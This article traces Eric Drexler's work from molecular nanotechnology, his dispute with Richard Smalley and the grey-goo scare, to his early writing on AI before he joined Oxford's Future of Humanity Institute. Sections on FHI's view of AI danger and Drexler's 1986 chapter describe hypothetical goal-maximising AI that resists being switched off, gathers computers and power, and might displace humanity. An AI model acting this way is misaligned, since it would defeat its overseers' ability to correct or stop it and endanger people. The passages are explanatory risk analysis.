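# Eric Drexler's move from molecular nanotechnology to AI strategy at Oxford

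## Who is Eric Drexler, and what was he known for before Oxford?

K. Eric Drexler (born 1955) is an American engineer who originated the idea of molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things with nanoscale machines that position reactive molecules. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, or a few atoms across, and the working parts of these machines would be about the size of the large molecules in a living cell. In 2011 Drexler joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, where he became known for a second body of work, on AI. Its central claim is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at most intellectual tasks, need not take the form of a single machine with its own goals.

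### The 1981 paper

Drexler earned a bachelor's in interdisciplinary science in 1977, a master's in engineering in 1979 and a doctorate in 1991, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the biographical entry *Kim Eric Drexler*. As a student he worked with Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who was designing space colonies, and he wrote his master's thesis on a solar sail, a thin reflective sheet that sunlight pushes along. In 1979 he came across "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman had suggested that ordinary machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones, down towards the scale of molecules.

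Drexler's first paper on molecular nanotechnology was *Molecular engineering*, four pages in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Drexler (1981) pointed out that chipmakers handle atoms in bulk, so the graininess of matter spoils their devices as the devices shrink. Living cells work in the opposite direction, building up from individual molecules. The ribosome, the cell's protein factory, reads genetic instructions and links amino acids into chains, which fold into working parts. Drexler proposed that engineers design new proteins, have bacteria make them, let the proteins assemble themselves into simple machines, and then use those machines to build better ones out of tougher materials.

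An obvious objection to designing new proteins was that chemists in 1981 could not predict how natural ones would fold. Drexler answered that a scientist has to explain every natural protein, whereas an engineer needs only some proteins that fold predictably. Natural selection favoured proteins that work, whether or not their folding was predictable, but a designer is free to choose the predictable ones. A chain of 1,000 amino acids allows about 10¹³⁰⁰ different sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would still be about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

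The rest of the paper compares factory parts with molecules that already do the same jobs. Drexler matched an electric motor with the motor that spins a bacterium's tail, a rotary bearing with a single chemical bond, and the program of a computer-controlled machine tool with the genetic system. He argued that engineers could assemble such molecules into manipulators. Protein machines need water and mild temperatures, but they could build a second generation of machines from compact, strongly bonded structures that need neither. He answered the worry that errors would accumulate by pointing out that some cells copy DNA with about one error in 10¹¹ units, a failure rate that engineers tolerate easily. He expected the whole process to run without workers, so the labour cost of making things, including more production equipment, could approach zero.

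The argument is not a proof, and Drexler did not present it as one. He compared it to judging that someone could make a clock from zirconium, which people accept without seeing the drawings because clocks and zirconium are both familiar. He wrote that a sceptic would have to hold that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. His claim that protein design would become feasible has held up very well. By 2006, according to his later account, designing and making a new protein took weeks. His claim about the second generation remains untested, and the analogy with nature is weakest here because no cell builds rigid machinery that works dry.

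### *Engines of Creation*, the Foresight Institute and *Nanosystems*

In 1986 Drexler introduced molecular nanotechnology to general readers in *Engines of Creation*. The book described the assembler, a nanoscale machine able to build many structures, including copies of itself, and discussed the consequences for medicine, spaceflight and, in one chapter, AI. Marvin Minsky, an MIT professor and a founder of AI research, wrote the foreword. That same year, Drexler and Christine Peterson, whom he had married in 1981, founded the Foresight Institute to promote the technology and prepare for it. He still chaired the institute in 2001, when *Scientific American* published his article *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*.

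Minsky also made the doctorate possible. MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science refused to approve Drexler's plan of study, so he took the degree through the Media Lab, with Minsky as his adviser. The university's catalogue lists the thesis under architecture. Drexler has since called Minsky "my mentor at MIT", in a speech that MIT Technology Review reported. Unlike the popular book, the thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), assembles the analytical tools for modelling machines whose moving parts are specified to the molecule, then uses those tools to design systems for computing and manufacturing.

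Drexler combined his thesis with material from a course he had taught at Stanford in 1988 to produce *Nanosystems* (1992), his main technical book. It begins with the physics, covering scaling laws, molecular dynamics, uncertainty in a part's position, errors and damage, and energy loss. It then covers bearings, gears, computers and manufacturing equipment, followed by possible routes to such technology from the chemistry of the day.

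*Nanosystems* also changed Drexler's design. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his first book, Drexler (2006) wrote that further study had shown self-copying assemblers to be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that desktop-scale factories would work better. The change came too late to prevent the popular image of runaway "grey goo" or his public quarrel with the chemist Richard Smalley. In the years before Oxford, he helped lead the 2007 *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*, which several US national laboratories hosted. The National Space Society's *K. Eric Drexler* profile also lists him as chief technical adviser to Nanorex, which wrote design software for DNA structures.

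### What the machines are meant to do

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a liquid and react when they happen to collide at the right angle with enough energy. The chemist chooses the ingredients and the conditions and has little say over where on a large molecule the reaction takes place. An assembler would take over the choice of place. The usual comparison, which appears in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, is with an industrial robot arm, and the cycle would go roughly like this:

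1. The tip of the arm picks up a small molecule with a reactive end.
2. Following a program, the arm carries the molecule to one particular spot on the object under construction. Heat makes everything at this scale jitter, but in a stiff enough structure the jitter is smaller than the distance between atoms.
3. The arm presses the reactive end into place and a bond forms there and nowhere else.
4. The machine checks the result, rejects a faulty piece, and starts again.

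Repeat this often enough and the product is an object in which every atom sits where the design puts it.

Drexler later used the name atomically precise manufacturing (APM) for the same goal of building factories whose nanoscale machinery makes products to atomic specification. The machines would stay in fixed positions, like the equipment on a production line, and join molecular building blocks under digital control. In the 2006 letter, Drexler estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less, with raw materials as the main cost, at perhaps a dollar per kilogram. He argued that such a factory could make a wide range of products by comparing it to a computer, which replaced the typewriter, the record player and the drawing board because it arranges bits, which make up every kind of information. A factory that arranges the building blocks of matter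 would have a similar range.

In a conversation written up by Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, Drexler said that atomically precise manufacturing does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, and that he had never claimed assemblers could build everything that could exist.

Nobody has built such a factory, or an assembler of the kind the 1986 book envisioned. Chemists have made many simple molecular machines, but *A molecular assembler that produces polymers*, a 2020 paper on one of them, describes the practical uses of such machines as "still at the proof of concept stage". Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes Drexler as saying in 2022 that the field was still building the tools needed to build further tools. Researchers also disagree about the route. Open Philanthropy distinguishes a "soft" path, which uses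 self-assembling molecules such as folded DNA, from a "hard" path, which uses microscopes to place atoms one at a time. Drexler favours the soft path.

Drexler's method is exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out the capabilities of technologies that cannot yet be built. He looks for a lower bound on what is possible, with generous safety margins, and does not try to predict which designs people will build or when.

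In Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, the opening chapter of their 1991 popular book, Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit claimed as an example that someone could have conceived and analysed molecular nanotechnology, though not built it, using the science of forty years earlier. The same example shows the method's weakness. A sound calculation can show that physics permits a machine but provide almost no information about how much it would cost or how long it would take to develop. Readers who mistake a lower bound on what is possible for a forecast will be disappointed.

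### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, with three years of initial funding through a new interdisciplinary school that the author James Martin had endowed at Oxford. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) tells its history as an insider and warns that his account is not unbiased. FHI's central subject was existential risk, meaning the ways humanity could go extinct prematurely or permanently lose its long-term potential. In the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their published work was on the ethics of human enhancement.

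Members of the group had worried about AI for years, but it had not been a core part of their research. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg dates the institute's turn towards AI to a conference in January 2011, where participants passed around an early manuscript. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Drexler arrived during this shift and stayed until the institute, which had made AI one of its signature subjects, closed in 2024.

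### The picture of AI danger

The prevailing worry at FHI combined several distinct ideas. One was superintelligence, which is a level of ability and doesn't imply that a system has any particular goal, or any goal at all.

The AGI agent supplies the aims. It is a single, generally intelligent system that acts in the world to advance its own goals, and theorists usually modelled it as the maximiser of a utility function. A utility function U gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. For each action *a* open to it, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, and adds up the results:

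EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose U counts proofs of mathematical theorems. Human welfare isn't part of the sum, so the agent gives it no weight, except where people can help or hinder the production of proofs. The agent also never has enough proofs.

The argument that such a system would be dangerous rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system might have proving theorems as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps. A theorem-prover will find more proofs if it has more computers and nobody switches it off, and the same conditions would help an agent with almost any other goal. Sandberg concludes that high intelligence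 does not guarantee moral behaviour, and that dangerous behaviour is a common outcome unless designers take care to avoid it. Neither thesis establishes that anyone will build an open-ended maximiser.

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could produce a still better successor, and so on. In Bostrom's book, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of making further improvements. If a system does its own design work, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, growth is exponential as long as the difficulty stays constant. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate. The pace therefore depends heavily on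 the difficulty, which nobody could reliably estimate when Drexler came to Oxford.

Together, these ideas describe one system that improves itself faster than anyone can respond, then pursues a goal its designers specified badly, with nothing strong enough to stop it. FHI researchers looked for ways to prevent this by isolating the system, making it accept interruption and correction, or having it learn human values from behaviour. Most of that work assumed the system would be an agent. But a system could be superintelligent without being an agent, and AI research could speed up through many separate tools, without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler's later work on AI starts from those two possibilities.

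## What did he write about AI before he went to Oxford?

Drexler had published rough versions of both ideas in 1986, in *Engines of Creation*. Readers remember the book for the assembler, but its fifth chapter is about thinking machines, and the chapters on danger and strategy discuss AI alongside the assembler. His interest in AI therefore predates Oxford, though it remains to be shown how much of his later position was already in the book.

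### Technical AI and social AI

Drexler began the chapter by arguing that a thinking machine need not resemble a person in shape, purpose or mental skills. He expected some AI systems to be powerful designers with few of the traits of an educated human being. He called this kind technical AI because it is adapted to deal with the physical world. Social AI deals with human minds, so it has to understand speech and work out what people want. The test that the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, is mainly a test of social AI. A system could fail it badly and still design engines superbly, and Drexler thought design ability would do more to speed up technology.

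His main example was EURISKO, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat. EURISKO used heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which ideas are worth trying, and could improve its methods by applying heuristics to its own heuristics. It designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament, and it came up with new three-dimensional components for microchips. This is fairly weak evidence for automated engineering in general. A war game has written rules, so a program can score many fleets without building any, but most engineers can't test their designs that way.

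The two labels describe what a system is good at, not whether it has goals of its own. A technical AI might hand its designs to a human engineer and stop, or it might go on to get them built. Drexler also expected systems to combine the two abilities eventually. He imagined such a system controlling energy, materials and assemblers, and making whatever its owner asked for. He called it a "genie machine" and thought the old legends about genies were a fair warning.

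### How fast could an automated engineer work?

Drexler treated design as a kind of evolution, in which an engineer generates variations, tests them and keeps the best. He expected computers to take over this work gradually. Computer-aided design would first help people generate and test ideas faster. Successors to EURISKO would then suggest designs and fill in the details of people's designs, and at some point complete systems would work on their own and outpace human engineers.

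To estimate their eventual speed, he compared the brain with electronics:

1. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, responds in thousandths of a second. Experimental electronic switches in the 1980s responded about a hundred million times faster.
2. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals about a million times faster. The smaller of the two ratios sets the limit, so an electronic device built like a brain would run about a million times faster than a brain.
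3. Assemblers could fit the device into less than a cubic centimetre. Signals would have less far to go, which raises the figure to over ten million.
4. Such a device might overheat, so for his worked example Drexler went back to a million.

The example is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of circuits and cooling channels, with a water pipe bolted to each end. It draws 15 megawatts and does as much design work every ten seconds as a human engineer working eight-hour days does in a year. Drexler gave enough figures for readers to check them against one another.

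| Drexler's figure | Check |
|---|---|
| Over ten million times faster in a cubic centimetre | A human brain is about 1,400 cubic centimetres, so each dimension shrinks about 11 times, and 11 × 1 million = 11 million |
| A year's work in ten seconds | 365 days × 8 hours = 10.5 million seconds, and a millionth of that is 10.5 seconds |
| Centuries of work in an hour | 3,600 ÷ 10.5 = about 340 years |
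| 15 megawatts of power | A brain runs on 15 to 20 watts, and a million times that is 15 to 20 megawatts |
| Almost two kilowatt-days every ten seconds, for about a dollar | 150 megajoules = 1.7 kilowatt-days, but a dollar implies 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, which was cheap even then |
| Three tons of water a minute, leaving boiling hot | 15 megawatts heats that flow by about 72 °C, enough to take it from 28 °C to boiling |

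The arithmetic is sound except for the price of electricity, which hardly matters here, but the assumptions are more doubtful. Drexler derived the millionfold figure for a device that copies the structure of a brain, then applied it to automated engineering systems. A working copy of a brain would presumably have a person's social understanding and wishes, and he had just argued that an engineering system needs neither. For a technical AI designed some other way, the comparison with synapses shows that fast hardware is possible, but gives little indication of how fast the program would be or whether anyone could write it.

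He recognized that experiments would slow the machines down, but he thought assemblers would reduce the delay. Today's engineers test so much because ordinary materials are unpredictable. Nobody can calculate exactly how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, since the result depends on tiny cracks. Assemblers would make objects to exact specifications, so designers could calculate more and test less. When designers still needed tests, assemblers could build microscopic apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once.

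This helps less than it seems to. For a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, a one-minute wait is equivalent to almost two years. Wherever calculation isn't enough, the machine would spend nearly all its time waiting for experiments. Drexler's answer is plausible for a bearing in which the position of every atom is known. It is much weaker for a drug, because the uncertainty is about the patient's body, and a better-made drug does not remove it.

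Drexler used the millionfold figure again in the chapter on dangers. He wrote that if automated engineering systems worked that much faster than people, a year's use would yield "a million years' worth of engineering advance". That result depends as much on the number of machines as on their speed. One sapphire block running day and night for a year would do the work of about three million engineers. The United States had more than a million engineers in 1986, so this is at most about three years of American engineering. Matching a million engineers working for a million years would take over 300,000 blocks, which would draw about 5 terawatts, roughly half the world's rate of energy use at the time. Drexler did write of systems in the plural, and he cited the AI researcher John McCarthy's remark that if one artificial mind is possible, so are ten thousand cooperating minds in a building.

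In Drexler's account, AI and assemblers speed each other up. Better design software helps people develop molecular machinery, which leads to assemblers. Assemblers build smaller and faster computers, which run better automated engineering systems, which in turn improve the assemblers and everything else. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is a similar loop, but it depends on machines designing more intelligent machines, whereas much of Drexler's depends on manufacturing. Drexler also expected many fields to soon reach the limits set by natural law, and progress there to stop.

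### The dangers, and who would hold the machines

In the chapter on dangers, Drexler wrote that AI systems working together could out-think whole societies and, depending on their natures and goals, might gather enough knowledge and power to displace humanity. He concluded that people would have to find ways of living with thinking machines and making them "law-abiding citizens". The passage shows that in 1986 he took seriously the possibility of AI with goals of its own. This is recognisably the worry that prevailed at FHI 25 years later, though the resemblance does not show that one led to the other.

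Drexler wrote more about what people might do with AI. He thought technical AI could give one side a sudden military lead, and warned in *Engines of Creation* that "a lag of a single day could be fatal". If an AI thought a million times faster than a human, a one-day lead would equal about 2,700 years of human thought. He also feared that totalitarian states that no longer needed workers or soldiers might discard most of their people.

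Drexler spent much of the strategy chapter arguing against trying to stop the research. He argued that if individuals refused to do the work, others would do it, and that if one country banned it, a less scrupulous state would take the lead. A worldwide ban would have to define what was forbidden and include a way to verify compliance. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large facilities, which inspectors can look for, but ordinary computing leads to AI in small, useful steps, and software is intangible. Enforcing a ban by war would mean conquering nuclear powers and then trusting the conqueror to watch the whole world forever. He did want activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold back particular threats until defences were ready.

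He also opposed a secret national race, because the Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could. He thought sharing everything equally would be unsafe too, since two gunmen with their weapons drawn are evenly matched but not secure. He recommended that the democracies, which he thought led the world in software and biotechnology, keep their lead and use it carefully. He called whoever is ahead the "leading force". It would do its early work on assemblers in sealed laboratories and use the time gained to build "active shields", automated defences designed to protect without threatening anyone.

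Drexler's example of a shield was a system in space that fires only on massed flights of missiles, whoever launched them. Nobody could use it to attack or to blockade space, and other countries could inspect the design to make sure. The shields against dangerous replicators would work more like an immune system, and Drexler was relying on the speed of the automated engineers to produce a defence against every physically possible threat. He admitted that his plan meant a greater concentration of power than any in history. To control it, he proposed checks and balances, openness, and a role for the Soviets if they would accept one.

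The strategy has a gap where it relies on AI. Automated engineers design the shields, so the leading force has to trust them before the shields exist. Drexler suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems, much as institutions control one another, and he noted that institutions made up of fallible people become reliable through redundancy. That is a reasonable starting point, but people in rival institutions usually have different interests and make different mistakes, while copies of one program might share both. Whether a group of AI systems can police itself depends heavily on how independent its members are, which can't be determined from the analogy with institutions.

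Drexler favoured the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's idea for handling disputes about technical facts, including whether people can trust a particular AI system. Advocates for each side would argue in public before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, accepted by both sides. The panel would report what is known and what remains uncertain, without recommending policy. The proposal relies on institutions to judge AI from outside and doesn't cover how to build a trustworthy system.

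### AI in his writing after 1986

Early readers of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) could hardly have missed the AI in it, though they did not always treat it as a separate subject. A 1987 editorial in the home-computing magazine *COMPUTE!* was mainly concerned with replicators, but it also listed artificial thinking too deep and fast for people to fathom, alongside free goods and invisible machines that remake the solar system. The book stayed in circulation for decades, and its website listed translations into six languages.

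The books that followed cover AI in much less depth. *Unbounding the Future* (Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, 1991) has chapters on medicine, the environment, accidents and policy, but none on AI. Its policy chapter, *Policy and Prospects* (Foresight Institute), describes an imagined race between Japan, Europe and the United States to develop molecular manufacturing rather than AI, though software expertise helps the Americans catch up.

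*Nanosystems* has no chapter on AI either, but it supplies the physics that a computer-aided design program would need. It also strengthens the hardware side of the 1986 argument, with designs for mechanical computers that would carry out about 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. Drexler did not offer a program to run on these computers. At that efficiency, the 15 watts that the sapphire block uses for each human-speed mind would support about 10¹⁷ instructions per second. If an engineer's thinking takes fewer than that, Drexler's 1986 power figures were too high.

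The omission fits the book's purpose. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that *Engines of Creation* had covered a wider range of possibilities than *Nanosystems*, to a less conservative standard of proof. Exploratory engineering could use known physics to put a lower bound on the speed of a computer, but in 1992 it had no comparable theory for calculating what a program would be able to design.

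The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, kept the idea of technical AI. It argued that once factories can make almost anything cheaply, product design may be the largest remaining cost. It wanted machines that could design products thousands of times faster than teams of human engineers, and held that this did not require the full range of human cognition. This is very close to Drexler's 1986 argument, but the statement is the institute's, not his. His own work on design software before Oxford was more modest. The program from Nanorex, a company he advised, helped people design DNA structures but did not design them itself. He also wrote two 1988 papers with Mark Miller on markets in computation, and the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* entry lists distributed computing and hypertext publishing among his contributions.

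Drexler opened a talk on AI, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), by saying that he had been working in the area for quite a while and that Minsky had chaired his doctoral committee. His publications support his claim to some continuity. By 1992 he had argued that a machine could surpass human engineers without resembling a person, that automated design would greatly accelerate technology, that AI might displace humanity, and that some AI systems could keep others in check.

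In 1986, Drexler distinguished technical from social ability in AI but expected later systems to combine them, and he proposed making machines with dangerous goals obey the law. He had not published a developed alternative to the AGI agent before he went to Oxford. His 2019 report added the argument that a collection of separate systems could do everything a single general agent could, and it explained how to limit each system's tasks so that none became dangerous.

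## What had the nanotechnology disputes done to his standing?

The disputes that made Drexler controversial were about nanotechnology, and they mixed up two questions. One was a question of chemistry and engineering: whether machines could build things by positioning reactive molecules. The other was who could speak for nanotechnology, and whether talk of its dangers would frighten the public and cost other researchers their funding. People on both sides often argued as if answering one question settled the other.

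Molecular nanotechnology had a following before it had many public critics. The Foresight Institute's first meeting, in October 1989, attracted about 150 people, and more than half of the talks covered subjects such as policy and the theory of computation, according to MIT Technology Review. The technical challenge came the next year in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. In *Nanotechnology Critique*, by Garfinkel and Drexler (1990), the science journalist Simson Garfinkel questioned whether the proposed machines could work. According to the introduction to the exchange, public debate had until then assumed the technology was inevitable and dealt only with its consequences.

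### Grey goo

In 1986 Drexler illustrated self-copying with an assembler floating in a bottle of chemicals. Each assembler takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy, so the population doubles in that time. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion assemblers. He calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, if the chemicals had not run out long before.

That limit is much less reassuring if the machines can feed on living things. Later in the book, Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He called masses of these replicators grey goo, a name he chose to convey that something could outcompete living things and still be worthless. The discussion takes up two paragraphs and a note.

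The idea of runaway self-copying machines became much better known than the rest of Drexler's book. The magazine *Omni* brought it to a mass readership in November 1986. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, included runaway nanomachines among the dangers he described in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired*. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), the hero tries to stop a swarm of self-copying nanobots before it evolves beyond control. The Prince of Wales asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to look into the risks of nanotechnology. In its July 2004 report, the Society concluded that self-copying machines were too far in the future to concern regulators.

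That year Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term, because it had raised fears that interfered with research on ordinary nanotechnology. He and Chris Phoenix had just published a design for manufacturing without free-living replicators. Drexler was withdrawing the claim that developing the technology would probably cause such an accident. He did not claim that physics rules out a dangerous replicator, and a design that avoids replicators would not stop someone from building one as a weapon.

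### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. He was a leading campaigner for a national programme of nanoscale research. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* records that he called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" in a US government report on the social implications of nanotechnology. He made the scientific case against them in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in the September 2001 issue of Scientific American, which also carried an article by Drexler.

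Smalley argued that a machine inserting one atom would need an extra arm to control each neighbouring atom. The electrons that hold an atom in place respond to every other atom nearby, so inserting one atom disturbs its neighbours. By his count, an ordinary reaction involves 5 to 15 atoms in a space about a nanometre across, and that many arms wouldn't fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atoms at the tip of an arm would bond to the atom they carry, so the arm often couldn't release it in the right spot.

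Drexler and seven colleagues replied later that year through the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where he was a research fellow. Two of those colleagues, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, repeated the argument in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Many reactions have only two reactants. A builder can fix one to a surface and bring the other to it on a single arm. Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose fine tip can move single atoms and molecules. The other atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them.

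A sticky arm can still release its load if the load bonds more strongly to the product than to the arm's tip. Some pairs of molecules won't meet this condition, but a builder needs only enough pairs that do. Freitas and Merkle also pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins without either problem.

The ribosome refutes Smalley's claim that both problems are fundamental. It is weaker evidence that the machines Drexler wanted could work, because a ribosome forms one kind of bond between a small set of building blocks. It is still unclear how many other reactions a machine could control this way.

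Drexler complained that Smalley had attacked a straw man. He said he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never individual atoms, and cited his 1981 paper as proof. But many readers had encountered a different version of his proposal. MIT Technology Review described the assemblers in his books as making any material that nature permits "one atom at a time". Smalley was attacking this popular version and mistakenly treated it as Drexler's technical proposal.

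Smalley and Drexler's group disagreed about how fast an assembler would work. Smalley imagined one that places a billion atoms per second. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so one machine would need about 19 million years to place them all, and he inferred that assemblers would have to copy themselves to be useful. Drexler's group objected that *Nanosystems* had suggested a rate a thousand times slower and that machines running at Smalley's speed would overheat. They were right about the book, but at the slower rate the job would take 19 billion years. A useful factory would therefore need even more machines than Smalley thought, and somebody has to explain how to make the first large batch.

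### Enzymes and water

In April 2003 Drexler wrote Smalley an open letter, which he also sent to several dozen leading researchers, decision-makers and journalists. It became the first of four letters in the *Chemical & Engineering News* cover story of 1 December 2003. Baum (2003) introduced the story in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Drexler had written that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, need no "Smalley fingers". Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. His main objection was that enzymes work only in water. Living things make an enormous variety of products in water, but they can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, and an assembler that works in water would have the same limits. To work without water,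 it would need a kind of chemistry that, he wrote, had eluded chemists for centuries.

Drexler answered that his factories contain no enzymes, because conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together. He gave three reasons why this could work in dry conditions:

1. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site can do some of the work that a solvent or an enzyme does.
2. A machine that holds two molecules in the best alignment lets them collide more than a trillion times per second. At his suggested rate of about a million steps per second, each step allows about a million collisions.
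3. Molecules that never meet can't react, so control of position prevents most unwanted reactions.

Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. This is a better objection than the one about fingers. Controlling a molecule's position stops it from reacting in the wrong place, but doesn't by itself prevent an unwanted reaction at the intended site, and a million collisions also give that reaction a million chances to happen. Drexler answered that if one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer must choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that the list of reactions that would work reliably must be "a very, very short list".

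Smalley had overstated his case about enzymes. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) included a further reply from Drexler, who pointed out that chemists had known since Alexander Klibanov's work in 1984 that many enzymes function outside water. This corrects Smalley's premise, but it doesn't show that a dry machine could make silicon or steel.

Smalley and Drexler were now arguing about the least secure step in Drexler's 1981 paper, the move from protein machines in water to rigid machines that work dry, and neither settled it. Smalley had to rule out every possible set of reactions to prove the machines impossible, but he argued by analogy with falling in love instead. Drexler needed just one complete set that works, and he had calculations for some of the steps. Steven Edwards complained in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006) that *Nanosystems* describes a manipulator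 arm of 4,000,000 atoms without specifying which atoms they are or how anyone would join them.

The quarrel in the letters also went well beyond chemistry. Smalley wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology, and he thanked Drexler for it. But his last letter ends by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". He had spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read 30 of the essays they had written beforehand, picked out as the best of hundreds. Nearly half assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. Thirty selected essays from one district are weak evidence about American children in general, but they show that the fear had reached some classrooms.

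### Where the research money went

President Clinton launched the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, in his budget request for fiscal year 2001. From then until fiscal 2015, Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) describes the initiative as a way of coordinating federal agencies' nanoscale research. The initiative does not give out grants. It grew out of informal discussions that the agencies began in the mid-1990s, when their programmes were producing better methods for measuring and manipulating matter.

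These origins probably explain more of the spending than the quarrel does. The agencies already had researchers working on materials, chemistry and electronics, and a programme covering the control of matter at the nanoscale could fund all of them, so the money could go elsewhere without anyone rejecting Drexler's proposal. Clinton's request also reached Congress before Joy published his essay, and more than a year before Smalley's article. Smalley may have had influence earlier, since he had spent years campaigning for a national programme, but his published objections came too late to shape its original design.

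In the 2003 exchange, Drexler called molecular manufacturing a systems engineering goal that uncoordinated science projects could not achieve. In his view, somebody had to design the whole system first and then organise the work on parts that fit together. Yet he also counted protein engineering, organic synthesis and work with scanning probes as progress towards it. Federal agencies supported research of these kinds, so public money was paying for some early steps towards molecular manufacturing, although nobody in charge had adopted it as a goal.

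The exclusion looks more deliberate in 2003, when Congress wrote the initiative into law through the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. In Rawstern's *Self-Assembly*, a newsletter of interviews, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute said the bill had included a study of molecular manufacturing until a last-minute change made it a study of "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, molecules jostling in a liquid fit together without a machine to place them. Peterson found the new wording absurd, since chemists and living cells do this all the time. Chris Phoenix, who ran research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, blamed lobbying by the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, and cited reporting by the journalist Howard Lovy. Both were campaigning for the original study, so their account of the motives is partisan, but the Act's text, which the National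 Academies reprinted, does order a one-time study of molecular self-assembly.

Lovy (2003), in *clash of nanotech titans*, argued that government and business had embraced Smalley's view because it was convenient, without carefully studying which side had the better science. If assemblers are impossible, nobody has to answer questions about grey goo. Smalley's own words lend this some support. In his open letter, Drexler quoted him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the NNI should go forward. Worry about funding would explain why Smalley spoke out so forcefully, but it would not show whether he was right about the chemistry.

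The New Atlantis (2004), in an article friendly to Drexler, added that lawmakers had molecular manufacturing in mind when they discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, while the business lobby was aiming for products like stain-resistant trousers. If so, Drexler's vision helped to win political support for a programme that then left it out. The article also claimed that no one had sustained a scientific case against him since *Nanosystems* appeared. That is a fair comment on the quality of the criticism, but surviving weak criticism is less evidence for his ideas than passing an experimental test would be.

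### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review. The National Research Council's study of self-assembly became the closest thing to one because the committee decided to look beyond its instructions. After a workshop in February 2005, it considered the wider question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision.

They dealt with self-assembly quickly. It is feasible for materials and simple devices, since manufacturers already use it for both. It is harder to use for complex products because it has no way of correcting errors. If each of N parts has a small chance ε of being misplaced, the chance of a perfect product is (1 − ε)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−εN). With one error per million parts, a product of a million parts comes out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, and one of ten million parts about once in 22,000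 attempts. Making a complex product therefore requires guiding the parts or finding and removing faulty ones.

The National Research Council committee was careful in judging Drexler's kind of factory. It described the proposed systems as either highly miniaturised scanning probe instruments or engineered relatives of the ribosome. To make large objects cheaply, they would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. The committee acknowledged that proponents had published technical arguments that such performance was attainable. It also gave examples that count against Smalley's claim about water, including the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which works in a non-watery region.

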